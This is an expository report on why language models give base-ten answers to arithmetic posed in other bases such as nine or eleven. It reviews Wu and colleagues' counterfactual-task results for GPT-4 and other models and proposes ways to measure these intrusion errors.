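# Familiar answers to altered tasks, such as base-ten sums under a base-nine instruction

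## Default tasks, altered versions and two explanations of success

In base ten, 27 + 62 is 89, but in base nine it is 100. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes answer 89 even when the question tells them to work in base nine. That answer would be right if the instruction about base nine were absent. Researchers study errors like this because they bear on whether a model that adds correctly in base ten has learned addition or something that works only in base ten.

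### Place value, bases and carrying

A number is distinct from the numeral that represents it. Six objects and seven objects make the same total however it is written. Writing that total as "13" means choosing to group the objects by ten, which gives one group with three left over. The University of Houston's *Arithmetic in Other Bases*, a course text, uses this example to introduce other systems. It groups the same objects by eight, which gives one group with five left over, so the total is written "15" in base eight.

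The size of the group is the base, or radix. In a place-value system the rightmost digit counts units, the next digit counts groups, the next counts groups of groups, and so on. In base ten, 27 means two tens and seven units. In base nine it means two nines and seven units, which is twenty-five, and 62 means six nines and two units, which is fifty-six. Their sum is eighty-one, or nine nines, which is written 100 in base nine. Base nine has only the digits 0 to 8, since nine units make a group. Bases above ten need extra digits, which by convention are letters, with A for ten and B for eleven.

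Column addition works in any base without converting the numbers, provided that each carry stands for one group of the right size. In base nine, the right-hand column of 27 + 62 holds 7 and 2, which make nine, so the column gets a 0 and a 1 is carried left. The next column holds 2, 6 and the carried 1, which also make nine, so it gets a 0 and another 1 is carried, giving 100. In base ten, neither column reaches ten, so there is no carry and the sum is 89.

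Donald Knuth's textbook *The Art of Computer Programming* (1980) states the method for any base b of two or more, under the name Algorithm A:

1. Start at the rightmost column with a carry k of 0.
2. Add the two digits in the column and k. Write down the remainder after dividing this total by b. The new k is 1 if the total was b or more, and 0 otherwise.
3. Move one column to the left and repeat step 2. When the columns run out, write the last k in front.

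The carry never exceeds 1, because a column's total is at most (b − 1) + (b − 1) + 1, which is less than 2b. These instructions depend on the base only through b, so the same steps give a base-nine sum when b is 9 and a base-ten sum when b is 10.

### Models, prompts and examples

A language model is a program that estimates which text is likely to follow a given text. Developers set its internal numbers by training it on very large collections of writing, much of it from the web. They call this stage pretraining. The user's text is the prompt, and the model's answer is a continuation of it.

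Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, wrote prompts for unusual bases that state the conditions in one part and the sum in another. In an example from their talk slides, the prompt tells the model that it is a mathematician, tells it to assume that all numbers are in base nine with the digits 0 to 8, and asks for 27 + 62. The base-ten prompt differs only in the name of the base and the list of digits.

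A prompt may also contain solved examples of the task, called in-context examples or shots. The number of examples gives the prompt its name, such as 8-shot, or zero-shot if there are none. The examples do not change the model's internal numbers. Finally, a model may write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before its answer. A common way to get these steps is to end the prompt with "Let's think step by step."

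### A notation for tasks and their variants

Wu and colleagues treat a task as a function, f_w(x). Here x is the input, for instance the pair of numerals 27 and 62, and w is the set of conditions under which someone works out the answer. Their term for w is "world model", though it can be as modest as a number base. In programming, w would cover such things as whether a language counts the items of a list from zero or from one. With the base in place of w, the opening example reads

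f_10(27, 62) = 89 and f_9(27, 62) = 100.

A default task is a task under its usual conditions, which Wu and colleagues describe informally as the conditions behind most instances of the task in collections of text. For addition, this means base ten. A counterfactual variant is the same task with one condition changed, such as addition in base nine. A variant only has to depart from the default, so it can be a familiar idea, and Wu and colleagues do not claim that their variants are missing from the training text. Changing the condition also does not change the reasoning. The steps of column addition are the same in both bases, but the mapping from inputs to outputs differs.

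The model's own answer needs a symbol too. Wu and colleagues write h(f, w, x) for the answer to which the model gives the highest probability, when the prompt describes the task f, the input x and the conditions w:

h(f, w, x) = the y′ that maximises P(y′ | prompt for f and x, prompt for w).

In practice a decoding program only approximates this maximum. An evaluation then compares h(f, w, x) with the true value f_w(x), once under the default conditions and once under the changed ones.

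The familiar answer to a variant is f_default(x), the answer that would be correct if the question had been the default one. An intrusion error occurs when the model gives the familiar answer to a variant and that answer is wrong there. The second condition is needed because the familiar answer is often correct for the variant too. For example, 12 + 34 is 46 in both base nine and base ten. The two bases give the same result whenever no column total reaches nine, and on such sums a correct answer doesn't show which base the model used. Wu and colleagues therefore kept only sums whose result differs from the base-ten one.

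### A stored routine or a parameterized procedure

Suppose a model adds two-digit numbers reliably in base ten. One explanation is a stored routine, which works only under the default conditions. The other is a parameterized procedure, one general method that takes the changed condition as an input, as Algorithm A takes b. On their slides, Wu and colleagues write the stored routine as ADD_base-10(a, b) and the parameterized procedure as ADD_base(a, b), where a and b are the numbers to add and the base is a separate setting.

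Further base-ten sums may not distinguish these explanations, since a good base-ten routine and Algorithm A with b = 10 give the same answer to every one. Conventional tests vary the input x and keep w fixed, so they can expose a model that has memorised particular questions, but not one that has overfitted to the usual version of the task. The two explanations predict different results when w changes. A parameterized procedure should do about as well in base nine as in base ten, while a stored routine should do worse. If the model keeps using the stored routine despite the instruction, its wrong answers should be base-ten sums.

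These predictions hold only if the variant is about as hard as the default, which is difficult to establish. Wu and colleagues concede that base eleven has an additional digit and that base-nine sums are on average slightly longer, and they doubt that an objective measure of difficulty exists in every case. The predictions also require that the model understood the changed condition, which a comprehension check can test with an easier question. For base nine, the check asks which number comes after 78. The answer is 80 in base nine and 79 in base ten. A model that answers 79 may have ignored the instruction, in which case its failure at addition is weak evidence about how it adds.

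Even with both conditions in place, good performance on a variant is weaker evidence for a general procedure than it seems. A model may have seen enough base-nine arithmetic in training to acquire a separate base-nine routine, ADD_base-9, alongside the base-ten one. Or it may convert 27 and 62 to twenty-five and fifty-six, add those in base ten to get eighty-one, and convert the total back to 100, which gives the right answer but still relies on base-ten addition. Wu and colleagues discuss a parallel in music, where the task is to name a note of a well-known melody in an unusual key. A musician may recall the note in the usual key and then transpose it. This takes two steps where the default task takes one, so the extra step could explain a drop in accuracy. They add that relying on the usual key in this way may itself be a sign of overfitting to it.

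Poor performance is ambiguous too. Many people who understand place value would make mistakes in base nine if they had to answer quickly. Linguists distinguish competence, what someone can do in principle, from performance, what they do on a given occasion. Wu and colleagues suggest that people have the competence to adapt to new conditions but may need time to use it. The same could be true of a model that must answer at once.

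Wu and colleagues regard reasoning and reciting as points on a continuum. A model could plausibly have memorised common sums and still work out rare ones.

### What a model may have stored

"Stored routine" covers at least three different possibilities, and they fail in different places.

A model may have stored individual answers, such as "27 + 62 = 89", much as a child knows that 7 × 8 is 56 without working it out. There are 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers, so a large model could conceivably contain a table of all their sums. Such a table would not help with a sum that is missing from it, even in base ten.

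The model may instead have stored rules of thumb. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) uses the phrase "bag of heuristics" for an unordered collection of simple rules, as distinct from both a robust algorithm and memorised answers. One of its examples is a neuron (a single unit of the network) that activates when one of the numbers in the sum falls within a certain range. Suppose one rule is that a number in the twenties plus a number in the sixties lands between 80 and 98, and another is that final digits 7 and 2 give a final digit 9. Only 89 satisfies both. Such rules will give correct answers to many sums that were not in the model's training data, without column addition. In base nine, final digits 7 and 2 give a final digit 0, so the second rule is false.

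The remaining possibility is a method whose condition is fixed. Saint Louis University's *Addition of two whole numbers*, a course page, describes column addition as a procedure with an index, a carry and a running total, and it assumes that the input is in base ten. This algorithm is fully general in x, since it handles numbers of any length, including numbers that nobody has added before, but it has no variable for the base.

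Long base-ten sums can therefore distinguish a fixed method from a table of answers, and perhaps from a set of rules of thumb, but distinguishing it from a parameterized procedure requires a different base. On 27 + 62 in base nine, the fixed method, the table and the rules of thumb all yield 89 if the model uses them unaltered.

A general method may also rely on memorised facts. Knuth compares the one-digit additions inside Algorithm A to a memorised addition table. The Houston text builds a new multiplication table for base eight, in which 6 × 3 is 22, then multiplies longer base-eight numbers by essentially the usual method. A person who moves to a new base keeps the method and replaces the table. So a model could have a general method for carrying and still give wrong answers because it has only base-ten digit facts.

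### Intrusion errors and lower accuracy

Accuracy on a variant can fall without a single intrusion error. For 27 + 62 in base nine, a model that writes the 0 in the right-hand column but omits the carry gets 80. A model that adds in base ten and converts only the total gets 108, since 89 is one 81 and eight units. Both answers show some trace of the instruction, while the familiar base-ten answer, 89, shows none. Two models could each get 40 sums out of 100 right, even if one gave the base-ten sum in all 60 failures and the other made scattered errors.

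Published arguments do not always keep these apart. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) sets out to test whether models trained by reinforcement learning (a method that rewards good outputs) recite memorised answers when a question contains a novel premise. Its formal criterion is that performance should be far lower on the altered questions than on the ordinary ones. That criterion detects failure, but a model that was merely confused by the new premise would also meet it. The study also reports a more specific observation. One question changes the order of operations so that addition and subtraction come before multiplication and division, but the model's written steps follow the standard order. For example, 2 + 3 × 4 is 20 under the altered rule, and a model that answers 14 has followed the standard one.

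*MatheMagic* (2025), a benchmark that changes the rules of arithmetic, checks whether a model's answer would be correct under the standard rules. Researchers can then report how many of the wrong answers are familiar ones, which accuracy alone does not show.

An intrusion error is more informative than the bare fact that a model failed, but it does not by itself settle which explanation is correct. A model that applied a general version of Algorithm A to a base-nine question with b still set to 10 would answer 89, and so would a model that had memorised a table of base-ten sums.

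## Recognising a base-ten answer to a base-nine sum

An intrusion error is easy to recognise when the sum is 27 + 62, because the base-ten answer is 89 and the base-nine answer is 100. It is harder to recognise when the sum is 17 + 25, because the base-ten answer is 42 and the base-nine answer is 43. A model that answers 42 may have added in base ten, or it may have added in base nine and got the last digit wrong by one. To measure how often a model falls back on base ten, researchers need to know how often the two answers are this close and which other mistakes give the same number.

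### The gap between the two answers

The gap depends only on the base and on which columns carry. The rule for the gap and every percentage below without a named source are this report's own calculations, not published results.

Number the columns from the right, starting with 0, so that column i stands for 10^i in an ordinary decimal number. Let x_i and y_i be the two digits in column i, and let k_i be the carry that comes into it, which is 0 or 1. Algorithm A, Knuth's general method for column addition, writes the digit

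s_i = x_i + y_i + k_i − b·k_(i+1),

where b is the base and k_(i+1) is the carry that leaves the column. Now read the resulting numeral as if it were a decimal number, which means multiplying each s_i by 10^i and adding the results. The terms x_i + y_i add up to the base-ten answer. Each carry out of column i appears twice: it takes away b·10^i in its own column and adds 10^(i+1), which is 10·10^i, in the next. The net effect is (10 − b)·10^i. Therefore

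base-b answer, read as a decimal = base-ten answer + (10 − b) × (sum of 10^i over the columns i that carry in base b).

In 27 + 62 both columns carry in base nine, so the rule gives 89 + 1 + 10 = 100. Wu and colleagues use 59 + 37 in a base-eleven prompt. The right-hand column adds up to sixteen, or one eleven and five units, so it carries. The left-hand column adds up to nine, including the carried 1, so it doesn't. Each carry lowers the answer when b = 11, so the rule gives 96 − 1 = 95.

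The rule compares values, while a test compares what the model wrote, and in bases above ten the two comparisons can give different results. In base eleven, 45 + 35 has no carry, and its answer is 7A. If A counts as ten units, 7A is worth 80 when read as a decimal, as the rule predicts, but a grader can still tell "7A" from "80". An input that already contains a letter, such as 5A, has no base-ten reading, so a sum containing it has no familiar answer.

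The rule also implies that the two answers to a sum can differ by one only in bases nine and eleven. For two-digit sums, they differ by 0, 2, 20 or 22 in base eight, and by 0, 6, 60 or 66 in base sixteen when the inputs contain no letters.

### How often the answers coincide

Suppose a tester draws both numbers at random from the 72 two-digit base-nine numerals, 10 to 88. The right-hand digits run from 0 to 8, and 45 of their 81 possible pairs add up to less than nine. The left-hand digits run from 1 to 8, and 28 of their 64 pairs add up to less than nine. The chance that neither column carries is 45/81 × 28/64, or 35/144. The chances of the other cases can be calculated the same way, except that a carry from the right makes a carry on the left more likely.

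| Columns that carry in base nine | Example | Base-ten answer | Base-nine answer | Gap | Sums out of 144 | Share of the sums with a gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 12 + 34 | 46 | 46 | 0 | 35 | – |
| Right only | 17 + 25 | 42 | 43 | 1 | 21 | 19.3% |
| Left only | 52 + 61 | 113 | 123 | 10 | 45 | 41.3% |
| Both | 27 + 62 | 89 | 100 | 11 | 43 | 39.4% |

The base-nine and base-ten answers are the same for 24.3% of sums, so a model that ignored the base-nine instruction would still get that share right on an unfiltered test. Wu and colleagues discard these sums. In *MatheMagic*, the standard answer stays correct under the altered rules on about 20% of questions, and the paper reports that figure as a baseline.

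A base-ten answer is easier to recognise when the numbers are longer. Only 13.5% of sums of three-digit numerals have no carry, a smaller share than for two-digit numerals. Among sums that do carry, the share with just one carry, where the two answers differ by 1, 10 or 100, falls from 61% for two digits to 39% for three. With more carries, the base-ten answer is further from any answer that a single slip could produce.

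Base nine has no digit 9, so a model that answers 89 or 59 was not following the instruction when it wrote the 9. This sign is often missing, because only 27.2% of the sums with a gap have a base-ten answer that contains a 9. A 9 also does not prove that the model gave the familiar answer. For example, 98 would be an impossible base-nine answer to 27 + 62, but it would not be the base-ten answer, which is 89.

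### Other wrong answers to the same sum

A grader can have to distinguish many different errors in a single sum. In base nine, 48 + 57 is 116. The right-hand column adds up to fifteen, which is one nine and six, so it gives 6 and a carry of 1. With that carry, the left-hand column adds up to ten, which is one nine and one, so it gives 11.

| Answer | How a model could reach it |
|---|---|
| 116 | Correct addition in base nine |
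| 105 | Addition in base ten (the familiar answer) |
| 96 | Conversion to decimal (44 + 52) and correct addition, without converting back |
| 126 | Addition in base ten, then conversion of 105 to base nine |
| 106 | A lost carry from the right-hand column, or base-ten treatment of the left-hand column only |
| 115 | Base-ten treatment of the right-hand column only, or a slip of one in the last digit |

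Only 105 is an intrusion error under the strict definition. The last two rows, 106 and 115, are ambiguous because a model could reach either answer by changing base halfway through. Counting only exact matches will therefore miss some partial reliance on base ten, but counting 106 and 115 as well would include ordinary slips.

The third row needs separate attention because models do write out the calculation it involves. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) reproduces one model's steps for 66 + 50 in base seven. The model converts the numbers to 48 and 35, adds them to get 83, and converts the total back to 146. If it had stopped at 83, its answer would have been wrong, but it would have read the numerals correctly as base seven. The familiar answer, 116, comes from reading them as base ten. For numerals of two or more digits, these two errors always give different numbers because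 the familiar answer treats every group of seven as a group of ten.

When the numerals have one digit, ignoring the base and failing to convert the total from decimal produce the same wrong answer. In base seven, 5 + 6 is 14. A model that answers 11 may have ignored the base, or it may have worked out the total correctly and left it in decimal. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests base-seven addition with numbers of one to ten digits. On its one-digit problems, a wrong answer of this kind could not distinguish the two explanations.

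Written steps also complicate grading. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026), a study of long base-ten sums, counts a response as correct if any number in it is correct. Under that rule, "Maybe the answer is 1234, but really it is 9999" is marked correct when the sum is 1234. The rule does little harm when the prompt asks for just the answer. In base nine, though, a model may write the base-ten sum, the decimal total and the base-nine answer before it concludes, so the grader has to grade only the final answer.

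### What ordinary addition errors look like

Models also make mistakes when adding in base ten, and these errors show what slips look like when no unusual rule is involved. Bie and colleagues asked seven systems, including Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to add two random numbers of equal length. They tested 100 sums at each length from 1 to 100 digits. Accuracy fell as the numbers got longer, and most of the models already made a noticeable number of mistakes at 20 digits. The error rates are dated because newer models have replaced the ones tested, but the classification of errors is still useful.

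In a misalignment error, the model adds the numbers as though one of them had shifted sideways. For 555555 + 123456, a shift of one place turns the sum into 5555550 + 123456 = 5679006. Bie and colleagues count an answer as misaligned if its first six digits match such a shifted sum, for any shift of up to ten places. There are at most 20 shifted sums and about a million possible values for the first six digits, so they put the chance of an accidental match at about 0.002%.

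A close carry error is a wrong or missed carry from a column that adds up to 9 or 10, just below or just at the point where carrying starts. The grader reads the answer from the left and stops at the first wrong digit. If that digit is one too large and the column to its right adds up to 9, the model carried when it should not have. If the digit is one too small and the column to its right adds up to 10, the model failed to carry. For example, any answer in the thirties to 10 + 19 counts as a close carry error.

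These two classes cover 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's mistakes, 62.9% of GPT-5's and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Most of Claude Opus 4.1's mistakes were close carries, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro mostly misaligned the numbers. A third class, runaway answers, consists of answers at least 50% longer than the true sum.

Failures on close carries behave largely as independent events. If a model fails on each close carry with probability p, it gets a sum with n of them right with probability (1 − p)^n. Bie and colleagues tested this on sums with exactly 15 close carries, predicting how many a model should get right before its first failure. The prediction was often near the observed pattern, and nearest for Gemma 3 27B, a smaller open model from Google. Several other models made fewer mistakes than predicted at the last close carry.

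The two main classes are both hard to confuse with an intrusion on a short base-nine sum. Misaligning 27 + 62 by one place gives a number in the hundreds, far from the base-ten answer of 89. A lost carry gives an answer that is too low by 10 or more, but it never gives the base-ten answer to a two-digit base-nine sum. In 24 + 35, for example, the right-hand column adds up to exactly nine, so the correct answer is 60. A model that writes the 0 and loses the carry gets 50, while a model that adds in base ten gets 59.

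### Intrusion rate and intrusion share

Two measures are useful, and both exclude sums where the familiar and correct answers are the same. The intrusion rate is the fraction of the remaining sums on which the model gives the familiar answer. The intrusion share is the fraction of the model's wrong answers on those sums that are familiar answers. The rate equals the share multiplied by the fraction of those sums the model gets wrong, so a model that makes few errors can have a low rate and a high share.

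The counts in the next table are invented. Each model answers 200 base-nine sums on which the two answers differ.

| Invented model | Correct | Familiar answer | Other wrong answer | Intrusion rate | Intrusion share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 90 | 30 | 45% | 75% |
| B | 180 | 18 | 2 | 9% | 90% |
| C | 140 | 6 | 54 | 3% | 10% |

Model B makes far fewer intrusion errors than model A, but intrusions make up a larger share of its mistakes. If B were a later version of A, the lower rate would mean that the problem had shrunk, and the higher share would mean that the remaining mistakes came almost entirely from reliance on base ten. The share is also based on few wrong answers when a model is very accurate. B's 90% comes from only 20, and two more that weren't intrusions would lower it to about 82%.

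Both measures should count single attempts. Liu and colleagues gave eight models 32 attempts at each problem and recorded whether any was correct. A 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 solved 8% of three-digit base-seven additions on the first attempt and 98% at least once in 32 attempts. A score that credits any correct attempt would hide most of that model's wrong answers, and any intrusions among them.

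### How many familiar answers slips would produce

An intrusion share is hard to interpret without an estimate of what it would be if the model never fell back on base ten. A model that guessed at random would almost never give the familiar answer, but real slips tend to be close to the correct answer.

If each wrong answer to a two-digit base-nine sum has exactly one wrong digit, it can match the base-ten answer only when exactly one column carries in base nine and that column adds up to more than nine. If both columns carry, the base-ten answer has at least two wrong digits. If the one carrying column adds up to exactly nine, the base-ten answer contains a 9 and again differs in two places, as 59 does from 60. Exactly one column carries, with a total above nine, in 47% of the sums whose base-nine and base-ten answers differ.

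If the wrong digit is equally likely to be in any position and to be any of the eight other base-nine digits, the expected intrusion share is 2.3%. If it is always one too high or one too low, with equal probability, the expected share is 9.1%. Invented model C gave six familiar answers in 60 mistakes, and slips of the second kind would produce five or six without any use of base ten. Model A would give about eleven that way, but the table shows 90.

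Real models make some slips more often than others. In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, Levy and Geva (2024) gave Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, 5,000 sums of seven numbers each. Most of its errors were exact multiples of 10 or 100. In sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of errors affected a single digit, often not the last. For a sum whose correct answer is 833, the paper describes 823 or 633 as likelier errors than 834. Sums with a gap of 10 may therefore be a greater risk than those with a gap of 1, and the sums with a gap of 10 are more than twice as common.

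*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) reports a similar pattern on base-ten sums in GPT-J, an older open model. When GPT-J answered with a wrong number, the number was 10 too low in 45.7% of cases and 10 too high in 27.9%. The errors that were 10 too low were not significantly more common where the units carried, so lost carries do not seem to explain them. In base nine, the familiar answer, read as a decimal, is 10 too low in 41.3% of the sums with a gap. If 45.7% of a model's wrong answers to every kind of sum were also 10 too low, about 19% of its wrong answers would be familiar ones (0.413 × 0.457), even before counting slips of one. Whether base-ten slips carry over to base nine is untested here, so the 19% only illustrates how far the baseline can move.

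Two further regularities make a single baseline unreliable. Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, studied how splitting numbers into chunks affects a model's arithmetic, and found that on one class of problems the model always got the fourth digit wrong. *Benford's Curse* (2025) tested six open models on tasks whose correct digits were evenly distributed, and reports a bias towards small digits that also affects the models' wrong answers. In base nine the familiar answer is always lower than the correct one, so this bias would make some slips look like intrusions.

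A partial remedy is to count mirror answers, which are as far above the correct answer as the familiar answer is below it. For 52 + 61 in base nine, the correct answer is 123, the familiar answer is 113 and the mirror answer is 133. If a model slipped up and down equally often, the number of mirror answers would indicate how many familiar answers were accidents. GPT-J slipped down more often than up, so this count would be too low for a model like it. Base eleven can serve as a check because the familiar answer there is higher than the correct one. A tendency to slip down would raise the intrusion share in base nine and lower it in base eleven, whereas a model that was adding in base ten would give the familiar answer in both.

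## Addition in bases 8, 9, 11 and 16

In 2023, Wu and colleagues tested addition on four commercial models: OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, Anthropic's Claude and Google's PaLM-2. Newer systems have since replaced all four, so the scores below describe the models of early 2023.

The researchers randomly drew 1,000 sums of two-digit numbers for each of the bases 8, 9, 10, 11 and 16. Outside base ten, they kept only sums whose result differs from the base-ten result, so a model that ignored the base instruction would score 0%. Every model answered under two prompts, one that asked only for the answer and one that also asked for step-by-step thinking. The models ran at temperature 0, which means they chose the most likely next token instead of drawing one at random.

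GPT-4 was the strongest of the four. The table gives its accuracy in percent.

| GPT-4 | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums, answer only | 82.3 | 23.4 | 100.0 | 38.4 | 63.0 |
| Sums, with chain of thought | 60.2 | 38.6 | 98.2 | 56.5 | 74.0 |
| Comprehension check | 98.0 | 90.0 | 100.0 | 91.0 | 100.0 |

With 1,000 sums per base, the random choice of sums moves a score by only a point or two, so chance doesn't explain the differences between bases. The filter makes the sets slightly unequal, since every base-eight and base-nine sum in the test has at least one carry, while about 24% of random two-digit sums in base ten have none. This can't explain much of the differences, because GPT-4 got all 1,000 base-ten sums right when it gave only the answer, and most of those had a carry too.

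The other three models were nearly perfect in base ten and poor in the other bases. When they gave only the answer, they scored between 98.7% and 100% in base ten. In base nine, GPT-3.5 scored 6.6%, PaLM-2 2.2% and Claude 0.2% (two of 1,000 sums).

Chain-of-thought prompting raised GPT-4's accuracy in bases 9, 11 and 16 but lowered it by 22 points in base 8. Claude's accuracy fell from 22.3% to 1.4% in base 8 and from 32.4% to 6.6% in base 16. PaLM-2 got worse even in base 10, from 98.7% to 82.2%. Wu and colleagues suggest two possible reasons for the declines. A request to think step by step may lead a model to treat an easy sum as a hard one and overcomplicate it. Or the model may have memorised the answers to particular sums without knowing how to derive them, so that writing out the derivation gives it more chances to make a mistake.

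### What the comprehension check can establish

For the comprehension check, Wu and colleagues described the base in the same words as for the sums and asked the model for the number after a given one. They told it to count through the few preceding numbers first. In their printed example, the model has to give the number after 11A in base eleven, which is 120.

Each base has 200 of these questions. In 100 of them, the given number ends in the highest digit of the base, so the next number requires a carry. In the other 100, it ends in 0 and no carry is needed. Testing both cases catches models that carry too often or too rarely. The number after 70 is 71 in both base nine and base ten, so a model that ignored the instruction in base eight or nine and counted in base ten would still score 50%.

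GPT-4 scored 90% on the check in base nine, which means it made 20 mistakes. Even if all 20 were on questions with a carry, it got 80% of those right, far above its 23.4% or 38.6% on the sums. Most of its failures at addition therefore need an explanation other than a missed instruction. The evidence is clearer in base sixteen, where GPT-4 made no mistakes on the check but still got 26% of the sums wrong with chain of thought and 37% without it. When the models gave only the answer, the gap was widest for GPT-3.5 in base eight, which scored 96.5% on the check and 8.3% on the sums.

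The weaker models often failed the check. Claude scored 47.5% on it in base nine, and PaLM-2 scored 51.5% in base eight and 53.5% in base nine. Counting in base ten would have produced about the same scores. Wu and colleagues accept that a low score on the check makes the comparison harder to interpret, but they argue that a fall from near-perfect to near-zero addition is still strong evidence of procedures tied to base ten. They add that passing the check in base ten and failing it in other bases is a sign of overfitting. That is reasonable up to a point, but if Claude didn't recognize that the sums were in base nine, its 0.2% score is very weak evidence of how it adds.

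Passing the check is also weaker evidence than it seems. In base nine, the carry questions require only one digit fact, that 8 + 1 is 10, while the sums use 45 different pairs of digits. The check prompt asks the model to count, and the answer-only addition prompt does not, so a model could count correctly in base nine and still add in base ten.

### Common and uncommon bases

Programmers often write numbers in bases 8 and 16, while bases 9 and 11 have few practical uses. When the models gave only the answer, all four did better in both common bases than in either uncommon one. With chain of thought, the same was true of GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-2, but Claude scored 1.4% in base 8 and 4.0% in base 11. Scores this low are weak evidence of a difference between the bases.

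Wu and colleagues attribute the pattern to bases 8 and 16 being more common in training text, and call it a memorisation-like effect. The companies had not disclosed their training text, so Wu and colleagues inferred how common each base was from how people use numbers rather than measuring it.

Closeness to ten does not explain the pattern, since 9 and 11 are the two bases nearest to it. Difficulty doesn't explain it either, at least if difficulty means the number of digit sums a person would have to learn. Base eight has 36 different pairs of digits, base nine has 45, base eleven has 66 and base sixteen has 136. GPT-4 did far better in base sixteen than in base nine, although base sixteen has three times as many pairs.

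A model might do well in base sixteen because the base-ten routine rarely applies there, rather than because it has seen a lot of hexadecimal arithmetic. A sum such as 3C + 47 contains a letter, so it has no familiar base-ten answer for the model to give by mistake. If Wu and colleagues drew their base-sixteen numbers from all two-digit numerals, about 89% of the sums that passed the filter would contain a letter. This explanation does not work for base eight, which has no letters and where GPT-4 had its best score outside base ten. Frequency in training text is the better explanation there.

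### Longer numbers

Wu and colleagues also had GPT-4 add three-digit and four-digit numbers, with chain of thought. Accuracy, given in percent in the table, fell in every base.

| Digits in each number | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60.2 | 38.6 | 98.2 | 56.5 | 74.0 |
| 3 | 56.8 | 32.2 | 87.1 | 24.2 | 33.2 |
| 4 | 24.0 | 14.6 | 83.4 | 8.9 | 9.1 |

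Wu and colleagues found that accuracy declined much more slowly in base ten than in the other bases as sums got longer, which they attribute to memorisation. Each additional column gives a model another chance to make a mistake unless it has memorised the answer.

The argument is plausible for two-digit sums but less so for longer ones. There are 81 million ordered pairs of four-digit numbers, and GPT-4 is unlikely to have memorised the whole answer for 83.4% of them. It could more easily have memorised the sums of single digits in base ten and used them to add column by column.

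The accuracy of a general method with unreliable steps would also fall quickly as sums got longer. Suppose GPT-4 got each column right independently with the same probability. To score 38.6% on two columns in base nine, it would need a probability of about 62% per column, and would then score 14.9% on four columns, close to the observed 14.6%. The match is worse at three columns, where the predicted score is 24.0% and GPT-4 scored 32.2%. Even so, the same unreliable column method, used at every length, would produce roughly the observed base-nine scores without any memorised base-ten answers.

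The same calculation greatly overestimates accuracy in bases 11 and 16. It predicts 32% and 55% at four digits, but GPT-4 scored about 9% in both. GPT-4 also did worse than predicted in base ten, scoring 83.4% against a predicted 96.4%. Something besides accumulated column errors must go wrong on longer sums in these bases, but it can't be identified from accuracy figures.

### Worked examples in the prompt

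GPT-4 was much more accurate when the prompt included sums solved column by column. In the example for 25 + 68 in base eleven, the right-hand digits 5 and 8 add up to 12 in base eleven, so 2 is written and 1 is carried, which gives 92. Wu and colleagues tested up to 16 examples on two-digit sums and found the following accuracies, in percent.

| Examples in the prompt | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
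|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.2 | 38.6 | 98.2 | 56.5 | 74.0 |
| 1 | 97.3 | 48.1 | 99.7 | 25.7 | 49.1 |
| 2 | 99.1 | 67.0 | 99.9 | 44.0 | 57.8 |
| 4 | 99.4 | 79.7 | 99.9 | 68.4 | 70.6 |
| 8 | 99.7 | 85.8 | 100.0 | 79.6 | 83.5 |
| 16 | 99.9 | 88.4 | 99.9 | 86.9 | 88.7 |

One example raised GPT-4's score in base eight from 60.2% to 97.3%. A single sum can't teach base-eight addition to a model that lacks it, so GPT-4 must already have had most of the ability it needed but failed to use it reliably without the example, which made its zero-shot score a poor measure of what it could do.

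Accuracy in base nine improved more gradually, to 88.4% at 16 examples. Sixteen two-digit sums contain 32 columns, so they can show at most 32 of the 45 pairs of base-nine digits. GPT-4 had to work out the remaining pairs itself, so it was not just copying digit sums from the prompt. But the examples did supply the method. The improvement is good evidence that GPT-4 could follow a column procedure in base nine when shown one, and weaker evidence that it would have used one unprompted.

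Accuracy in bases 11 and 16 fell with one example, by more than half in base 11, then rose with more examples. Wu and colleagues suspect that the letter digits caused the drop, since only these two of the four bases use them, but they did not test this.

They conclude that the gains level off towards 16 examples and that more examples are unlikely to close the gap with base ten. This is fair for base nine, where the error rate fell only from 14.2% to 11.6% between 8 and 16 examples. In base eleven it fell by about a third, from 20.4% to 13.1%, and it isn't clear that the improvement had stopped.

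### The missing count of base-ten answers

Wu and colleagues tabulate accuracy but not how many of the wrong answers were base-ten sums, so their figures give neither the intrusion rate nor the intrusion share.

GPT-4 got 766 base-nine sums wrong when it gave only the answer, so the intrusion rate could be anywhere from 0% to 76.6%. Under the previous section's assumptions about slips, if every wrong answer were a slip in a single digit, about 18 to 70 of them would match the base-ten sum by accident. Hundreds of matches would be hard to explain by such slips alone.

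Claude's results come closest to indirect evidence of intrusion. A model that read every numeral as base ten would score 0% on the base-nine sums and 50% on the base-nine comprehension check. Claude scored 0.2% and 47.5%, and PaLM-2 was similar at 2.2% and 53.5%. But a model that was confused by unusual bases and answered haphazardly would also score close to zero on the sums, so the match is suggestive at best.

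Wu and colleagues released their prompts, code, data and the models' responses, so counting the wrong answers that match the ordinary decimal sum would not require running the old models again. For bases 8 and 9, a script could compare each wrong answer with that sum. In bases 11 and 16, the comparison makes sense only when the numbers to be added contain no letters, which is probably true of only a small minority of sums in base 16.

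### Models as judges of an altered sum

Developers often use one model to compare the answers of others. If that judge falls back on base ten, it could mark the familiar answer as correct, and a study that relied on it would undercount intrusion errors.

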